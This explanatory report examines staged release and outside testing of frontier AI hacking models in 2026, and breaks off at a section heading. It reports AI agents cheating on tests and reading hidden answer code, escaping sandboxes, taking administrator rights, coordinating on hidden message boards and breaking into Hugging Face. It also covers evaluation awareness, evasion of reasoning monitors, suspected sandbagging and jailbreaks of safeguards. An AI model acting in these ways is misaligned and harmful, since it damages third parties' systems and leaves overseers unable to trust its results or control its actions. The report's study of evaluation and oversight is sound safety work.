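| Tier | Who can apply | What approved users may do | Seats | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, confirm suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
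| Red Team Access | Organisations | Carry out authorised break-in tests and write exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Use the highest-severity techniques | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual researcher can now get into the lowest tier with a passport and perhaps a selfie. This is far more open than inviting 50 selected organisations, and it makes the programme look more like a permanent licence than a stage of release.

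Anthropic is mostly restricting who can use its models without safeguards, and it's harder to say what approved users gain from Mythos itself. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. But the two are roughly level in cybersecurity on the company's other tests, according to a footnote reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

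### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in its security programme, Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The version for the general public refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

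Full access went to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. The company set no end date for this restriction, but would widen access through Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, once it was confident that the safeguards had the right balance.

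OpenAI had a practical reason for the slow start as well as caution. Astra is a very large model, and a company spokesperson told Fortune that a limited release would also allow time to add computing capacity. Customers complained about the wait and Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. A developer with too few chips would have staged the release anyway, so the launch is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears.

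The public version depends on the model refusing forbidden requests. In an OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 therefore got past Astra's training, although OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts. No leak of the restricted functions seems to have become public.

Refusals also hinder defenders. On an OpenAI test of advanced security requests in August, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and only 2.0% for Daybreak Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a special model for the higher Daybreak Red tier, completed 95%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). In July, Hugging Face's staff couldn't use frontier models while responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity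 Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He thought Daybreak Blue closed that gap.

OpenAI hasn't named Astra's alpha testers, so it isn't clear what they achieved with it. Most of OpenAI's published results come from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it gave to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all rated high severity by Mozilla, and working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches and was still working on other fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on CyberScoop, reports that all the flaws have already been patched. The first account is more cautious, comes from OpenAI's own description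 and fits better with the slow pace of the Glasswing repairs.

### How long the window stays open

Approved defenders lose their advantage when an open-weight model of the same ability appears, because attackers can strip out its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has put the general lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones at about four months. UK AISI has estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. Counting from each model's limited release gives these dates:

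| Who gets access | From | If open models need four months | If they need seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's launch partners | 7 April 2026 | 7 August (122 days) | 7 November (214 days) |
| Partners who joined in June | 2 June 2026 | 7 August (66 days) | 7 November (158 days) |
| Astra's first testers | 3 September 2026 | 3 January 2027 (122 days) | 3 April 2027 (212 days) |
| Everyone else | No early access | None | None |

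Anthropic was more optimistic. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. All of these estimates are rough, because an open-weight model can catch up on general tests and still be worse at hacking, and a developer that distils a rival's model might close the gap sooner.

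A head start of four to seven months may not be enough. The open-source maintainers had confirmed 97 repairs in the first six weeks or so, and at that rate the other 1,499 reports would take almost two years. The rate should improve, since many of the reports had only just arrived and Anthropic offered $35 million in credits in August to groups that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But there were too few people to check and repair flaws, and a longer head start in finding them does little about that. Users also have to install the patches, and many hospitals and water companies are slow to do so.

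If rivals catch up on a fixed date, a full 30-day government review also costs trusted partners a quarter of a four-month lead.

One round of scanning is also not enough. Mozilla had worked on Firefox with successive Claude models all year, and its engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's model found its 81 flaws in the same browser. Defenders only need to find the flaws that attackers' models can find, and they can do that if they always have the newer model. Staged release can give them that lead only if developers repeat it with each generation and include the right defenders.

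### Who is left outside, and what staging leaves alone

Many of the companies on the first Glasswing list were among the richest in the world. One argument for choosing them is that their software runs on billions of devices, so a repair at Apple or Microsoft protects people who have never heard of Mythos. A small city's water company benefits from those repairs, but nobody scans its custom control software from 2009. Access was also unequal between countries. Landymore reports in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* that the EU had no access in April, although its officials had already met Anthropic at least three times. In August, defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off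 than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

Choosing partners also means the developer can use early access to favour some companies over others. Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, and JPMorganChase got a powerful tool before most other banks. Security is also a growing business for developers, and Fortune described sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. None of this proves favouritism, since any sensible list of partners would include Google and Microsoft. But outsiders can't check for favouritism when a developer won't name its testers, as with Astra.

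Published criteria would help, and Anthropic's tiers now come close to providing them for its own models. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the federal trusted-partner scheme that are based on what an organisation does. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. That would remove the commercial conflict, but the political one would remain while the US government helps to decide which power companies abroad may use the strongest tools.

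Wider access is fairer, but it also makes leaks more likely. If each partner had a 0.1% chance of a leak in a given month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that month would be 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need access. Its partners use the model over the internet and never hold the weights, so the company can limit the damage from a leak by shutting out any intruder it notices. To limit the damage further, it now makes customers replace their access keys at least every seven days. If the weights themselves were stolen, the developer couldn't cut off the thief, and staged release doesn't protect against theft from the developer itself.

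Supporters of a halt care most about the objection that all of this starts too late. In its account of Astra, OpenAI treats harmful action by the model as a danger during internal development as well as after release, and the Hugging Face attack had already shown why. Anthropic's tests are also evidence of this danger. In more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. But Mythos 5 could have misbehaved on Anthropic's computers before any partner had access to it.

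Withholding a model from the public may even lengthen the period when its developer has almost exclusive use of it. Project Glasswing did not limit Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview. A developer could also stage internal use, starting with a few closely watched tasks. The 14-day wait that Anthropic introduced in November is a small step in that direction.

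## Do outside tests find the dangers?

A developer that releases a model in stages has usually concluded from test results that the model needs extra care. A regulator with the power to block a release would also depend on tests. The clearest results so far concern hacking, because software can check whether an attack on a practice system succeeded.

### From single tasks to whole networks

The US and British institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with the previous version and two OpenAI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the upgraded model completed 90% of the hacking tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them on some when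 given specialised software. The testers also got round its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete such tasks before April 2025. Each task tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across several computers. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete one range, The Last Ones.

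| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network (32 steps) | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts |
| | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system (7 steps) | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a company network with no planted route in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
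| | GPT-6 Astra | Every run it finished |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and the Zero Energy results come from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones between April and May could be luck. But testers looking for a dangerous ability don't need a precise rate, because a single complete takeover proves that the model can do it, at least on that network.

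A model's failure at a dangerous task proves much less than a success would. In April, UK AISI warned that Mythos Preview's failure on the Cooling Tower test didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. A month later, the institute reported three successes on the test.

The institute has repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend as well. The institute also spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

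These tests measured ability. UK AISI ran the OpenAI models on Zero Energy without the cyber safeguards in the public versions, which an ordinary customer would first have to get past. The ranges used in April also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

Outside testers are also good at finding weak safeguards. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI experts testing GPT-5.5 found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

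### A week or two before launch

Testers rarely have much time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model compiled most of the list and the blogger spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The last row below comes directly from METR (2026).

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Other details |
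|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR had the smaller o1-mini for 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work took place in that week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR tested an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI gives the shorter figure, METR the longer |
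| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | The institute tested an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR had preliminary findings after 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days for UK AISI, one week for CAISI | CAISI's week included at least two or three days of attacks on the safeguards |
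| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 3 working days for UK AISI, one week for CAISI | Apollo Research gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | SecureBio tested two pre-release versions |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR used five tasks |

Many developers disclose no testing period, so the periods in the table may not be typical. The table also covers very different jobs. A specialist running a ready-made set of biology questions needs less time than someone inventing a test for deception.

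Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the testing periods in the table is that long, though METR's access to GPT-5 began about 20 business days before release. The American order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, usually 20 to 22 business days, so a developer would have to offer almost the full period to match the European figure. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, much less than the one to two weeks its own staff give for even the lightest round of testing.

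Apollo Research's experience with Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how too little time can prevent a formal assessment. Apollo received a first version of the model 12 days before launch and a second version two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. A less scrupulous evaluator might have run its old tests and reported finding nothing.

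Drug regulation offers some evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers' decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for deciding on new drugs. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before the agency's deadline with drugs approved at other times. In their original figures, the drugs approved just before the deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate was very imprecise, with a range from 1.3 to almost 28, because few drugs are withdrawn. Agency officials disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some of it but stood by the link.

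Even if the link is real, haste may not be the cause. The agency may take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge, and those might turn out badly however much time it had. The study still gives some reason to worry about reviews with a fixed end date. Voluntary AI testers also can't delay a launch, whereas a drug regulator can refuse approval or miss its own deadline.

### Set-ups that hide what a model can do

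A model's test score depends partly on its harness, the software that testers put around the model. The harness gives the model its tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it try again after a mistake. On OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the model's earlier work to keep the important parts available. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated what the model could do.

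Results also depend on how many tokens testers allow a model to use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI notes that raising the limit on UK AISI's cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. An attacker who spends more than the testers did may therefore get further than the models did in testing. A median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so many criminals could afford to spend far more. UK AISI accordingly describes its Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what these models can do.

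A tester who gets a model a week before launch has little time to find out which harness suits it. The developer already knows, and OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It also asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own tool for programmers, because many customers will use the models that way. This advice seems good, but it leaves testers relying on the company whose model they are checking. If they have time, they can guard against bad advice by trying other harnesses too.

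Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. For example, it may have seen the questions during training or may find the answers online. Secret tests like the NSA's reduce this problem.

### Tests that are too easy, and models that cheat

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR researchers give models a range of software tasks and record how long each task takes a skilled person. If a model can complete half the tasks that take a person four hours, and does worse on longer ones, its time horizon is about four hours. The method needs some tasks that the model fails, because otherwise researchers can't estimate the upper limit of its ability.

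Those tasks have been running out. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its latest set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. A month later it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". UK AISI had the same problem in May, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly 100% of the longest tasks in its limited hacking set.

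GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem much worse by cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which Sol had cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered neither figure reliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a time horizon that long would have been hard to measure even in a model that didn't cheat. METR still judged that Sol was not far above the best existing models and couldn't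 fully automate AI research, but the time horizon, its main measure, did little to support that judgement.

Cheating had distorted earlier results less severely. GPT-5.4 first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people read its runs and stopped counting successes it gained by cheating.

Sol was not an isolated case. In a study of cheating, UK AISI found that every model it examined had attempted to cheat without being prompted. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* reports that when the institute asked the models afterwards, they admitted the behaviour and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either. The institute believes it caught every successful attempt in its published results, but it would be hard to know if it had missed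 one.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a test called CheatBench to compare how often models take such shortcuts. Grok cheated in 78% of cases, Gemini and DeepSeek in 75%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Clear instructions, such as telling the model to do its own work, can sometimes reduce cheating.

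Cheating spoils a test of ability but also reveals a danger. METR published its findings on Sol on 26 June 2026, shortly before Sol took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. METR hadn't predicted that attack, and the examples it reported were far milder, but its evaluation had found the same tendency to go after the answers instead of doing the task.

### What testers can see, and what a model can tell

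With more access, testers can check whether a good result is accurate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle level, grey-box access, between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives testers a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Full white-box access also lets them retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability appears.

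Most outside evaluators get black-box access, which lets them query a model but not inspect its internals, and sometimes they also see its written reasoning. METR's access to Sol was good by current standards, since it included the model's raw reasoning and a version that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. But METR worked through an API and, in describing its access, does not mention seeing the model's internal activity.

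Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would uncover dangers that testers miss when they can only question a model, and they cite experiments in which testers found more weaknesses when they could use a model's internal activity. They don't say how many frontier models have passed a black-box test and then failed a white-box one. Their argument is plausible, because a model may have learned to withhold an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. But a careless or dishonest evaluator with deeper access could leak the developer's trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Controlled interfaces could let testers use some internal tools without holding a copy of the model.

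A model's written reasoning can change how testers interpret its results. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It put the model in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or cancel its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. Based on those scores alone, Apollo could have reported that the model didn't sandbag.

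But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples from this situation, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a control version. The scores don't show whether the model answered honestly because it always does or because it realised that someone was checking.

The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He expects later Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. Two versions are weak evidence for so strong a forecast, but the two findings together are worrying because reading a model's reasoning is currently one of the main ways to detect evaluation awareness,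 and it works less well if the model recognises a test without writing that down.

Testers can make tests harder to tell apart from real work, for instance by reusing tasks that customers have set. They can also study what a model does on real projects inside the developer, but that requires a closer relationship with the developer than a week of API access allows.

### How many clean runs are enough

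So far the trouble has been with runs that mislead the testers. A perfectly designed test can still miss behaviour that is rare.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want to be 95% sure, so they look for the value of *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For more than a few dozen runs, this value is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

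| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate the testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A developer could truthfully report 120 clean runs for a model that misbehaves, on average, once in 40 runs. A company that gave that model 10,000 tasks a day could expect about 250 failures daily.

In the earlier example of a fault that appeared once in 100,000 conversations, testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is feasible for short conversations, which would cost $30,000 in total at a hypothetical price of 10 cents each. An automatic grader would have to sort through the conversations, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have to check about 300 false alarms to find perhaps three real failures.

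Long tasks give an AI agent the most opportunity to do serious harm, but they are much harder to test at scale. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million. To finish them in two weeks, testers would have to run more than 13,000 copies of the model day and night.

The rule of three also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 52% of them, borrowing Apollo's figure. Only about 58 of the 120 clean runs would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the rate the testers can't rule out would rise from 2.5% to about 5%. If it recognised 98% of tests, only two or three runs would count and the result would be almost useless, but the testers wouldn't know what share of tests it had recognised.

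Testers look for situations that make a rare fault more likely, such as a tempting shortcut or a user who keeps asking, instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. If the right situation raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, about 300 runs would be enough to find the fault. This is why a few skilled people can find a jailbreak that millions of ordinary users never come across. But testers have to think of the right situation first, and a clean result covers only the situations they thought of.

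### Which dangers tests can settle

Outside tests are most reliable for dangers that are easy to recognise and only have to be seen once, such as hacking ability and breakable safeguards. Testers have found both in models from several developers, often within days. The tests can't show that a network is safe from a model that failed to break in, or that no jailbreak remains, but they rarely raise a false alarm about either danger.

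The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is harder to judge. Testers can compare what a model knows with what experts know, but they can't let it guide an amateur through making a real weapon, so they have to infer the danger from safer tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did slightly worse than earlier models on some of OpenAI's high-level biology tests, according to thezvi, who wondered whether they were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A small drop could also be due to chance or a side effect of other training.

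Testing whether AI can take over AI research is harder still, because software can't check much of the work. METR addressed this in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. It found that models were still improving exponentially on some measures. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

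These results suggest that the models still lack some of what a researcher needs. Such results are also slow to produce, because people have to read and grade the work. A time horizon based only on tasks with checkable answers could make a model look closer to replacing researchers than it is. But if a company's staff choose what to study, models that are poor at choosing might still speed up its research greatly. METR therefore also examines what happens inside companies, as it did in its assessment at Anthropic.

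The same approach has produced the strongest outside finding on whether models might act against their developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. A short test before launch would probably not have produced this alarming finding, although "plausibly" is well short of a measured probability.

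Testers are least able to rule out a model that behaves well only while it believes it is being watched. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol cheated, because a model that misbehaves so visibly is likely to get caught doing worse. It added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they could have learned to hide them. Opus 5.5's low rate on CheatBench may well mean that Anthropic has made its model more honest, but evaluators can't distinguish that from better concealment with ten business days of API access. They would need to examine the model's internal workings or watch it for a long time in real work.

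## Does vetting before release come too late?

When outside testers receive a model a week or two before launch, its developer may already have used it for months. Employees have the model write code, run experiments and help train or test other models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that these internal agents may work with fewer safeguards than the public version. Unlike a customer's agent, they may also have access to the company's model weights and safety tests, and be able to start training runs.

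A review just before release is early enough to prevent some kinds of harm. Criminals can't misuse a model that only its developer has, unless they steal it, so testers can check the safeguards against misuse shortly before launch. But a model can do harm on its own as soon as its developer gives it tools, which developers do during training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that harm can arise even from a model that never reaches customers.

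Training can also hide a fault before outside testers arrive. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues add that signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from a model's written reasoning, because the model has learned to phrase them innocently or leave them out. Someone who tests only the finished model would miss the earlier increase.

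### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of harm before release. It grew out of smaller breaches during training, two months earlier. These dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on an internal system |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
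| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator rights over the internal system |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The system fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI repairs it and restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
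| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model behind most of the attack, and its close relatives |

The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

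The agents were trying to pass a test that was partly impossible. 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI emphasises that the agents went looking for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They gained nothing either way, because most already had the answer they needed and the extra check they were trying to fool didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

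The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. They also used accounts and applications at other companies. By 19 July they had full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data. The company locked away the research model's weights and delayed training of its most advanced models, and the August pause followed. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI describing the consequences as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

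People at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. A team noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it, so they repaired the system without understanding what the agents had been doing there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that led to the discovery. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe.

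No release review would have covered the research model. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the model cheating, came out on 26 June, the day agents first gained administrator rights at OpenAI. But reviewers who test a model only as customers use it might have seen much less. OpenAI later found that a model's attempts to break into infrastructure during the hacking test could become more than 100 times less frequent with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This helps ChatGPT's customers, but it means that a product test that finds no problems is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a laboratory.

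### Other cases in 2026

Models from at least two other developers also got into outside organisations' systems, as Charnock and colleagues report. A review just before release would probably not have prevented any of the cases below, though earlier checks might have:

| Case | What the models were doing | Could a release review have prevented it? | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May: agents reached the internet and created a Hugging Face repository with other people's access tokens | Training | No, the models were still in training | Monitoring of training runs |
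| OpenAI, July: the Hugging Face attack | Hacking tests | No for the research model; for GPT-5.6 Sol it could only give a warning | A response to the May and June signs |
| Anthropic, three cases that it disclosed after OpenAI's: models entered the live systems of three organisations | Hacking tests | Probably not, since the test computers had internet access by mistake | A check of the test set-up |
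| Meta, August: news reports that a model had entered another company's systems | A hacking test | Probably not, for the same reason | A check of the test set-up |
| OpenAI, September: a research model gained limited internet access | Internal research | No, OpenAI was not about to release it | A check of the configuration |

The list is probably incomplete. Anthropic's cases went unnoticed at first, and a developer has little reason to publicise an agent that misbehaved without reaching anyone else's computers.

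Five of these seven incidents happened during hacking tests, which developers run partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. These tests are themselves risky because testers ask a model with reduced safeguards to break into systems. A law that required more testing before release would increase this risk unless it also set standards for containing the model. Moving the tests out of the company doesn't remove the risk. METR cites a UK AISI incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

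Skipping the tests would be worse, because developers would then sell models without knowing what they could do. Some of the remedies are fairly ordinary, such as checking before a test begins that a computer meant to be offline has no internet access. But an outsider can check this only with access to the developer's internal systems, which testers who get a model through an API don't have.

### Evaluators inside the company

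Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments as a remedy. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices, with the same access as employees, could examine a model long before its launch, as well as models the developer will never sell.

The paper gives five benefits:

1. Sensitive material stays on the company's computers. Remote testers need access over the internet, and someone could steal their credentials.
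2. Evaluators see the real systems. A developer could build a copy for outsiders, but it changes its own tools and permissions so often that the copy would soon be out of date.
3. They can follow up a surprise by asking the engineer who built the system or requesting more records.
4. They can find a weakness before it causes an incident, and then check whether the repair works.
5. If something does go wrong, they already have contracts and accounts and know the systems, so an investigation can start sooner.

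A developer and its evaluators have to settle seven questions first. The paper's recommendations go well beyond current practice:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; the models' alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Testing systems, questioning staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
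| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or permanently | Permanently |
| When do they come, if they can't stay? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | On a schedule, and after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
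| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; later also a government, if the others fail to act |

In one proposed test, evaluators would tell a capable model to try to escape from the environment the company actually uses, and see whether anyone notices. In another, they would examine versions of a model from different points in training to catch faults that are hidden in later versions. They could also ask the company's researchers whether they expect today's alignment methods to work in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not.

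Outside evaluators could well have found one of the gaps behind the Hugging Face attack before it happened. OpenAI has programs that check its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they didn't run on the hacking tests involved. The company has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic, but that small share can include some of the most dangerous work. An evaluator assigned to start by listing what the monitors skipped would have had a good chance of noticing the gap. Evaluators with access to incident records might also have connected the events of May with those of late June. That is less certain, because OpenAI's own employees had the same records and didn't connect them in time.

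### The first two assessments

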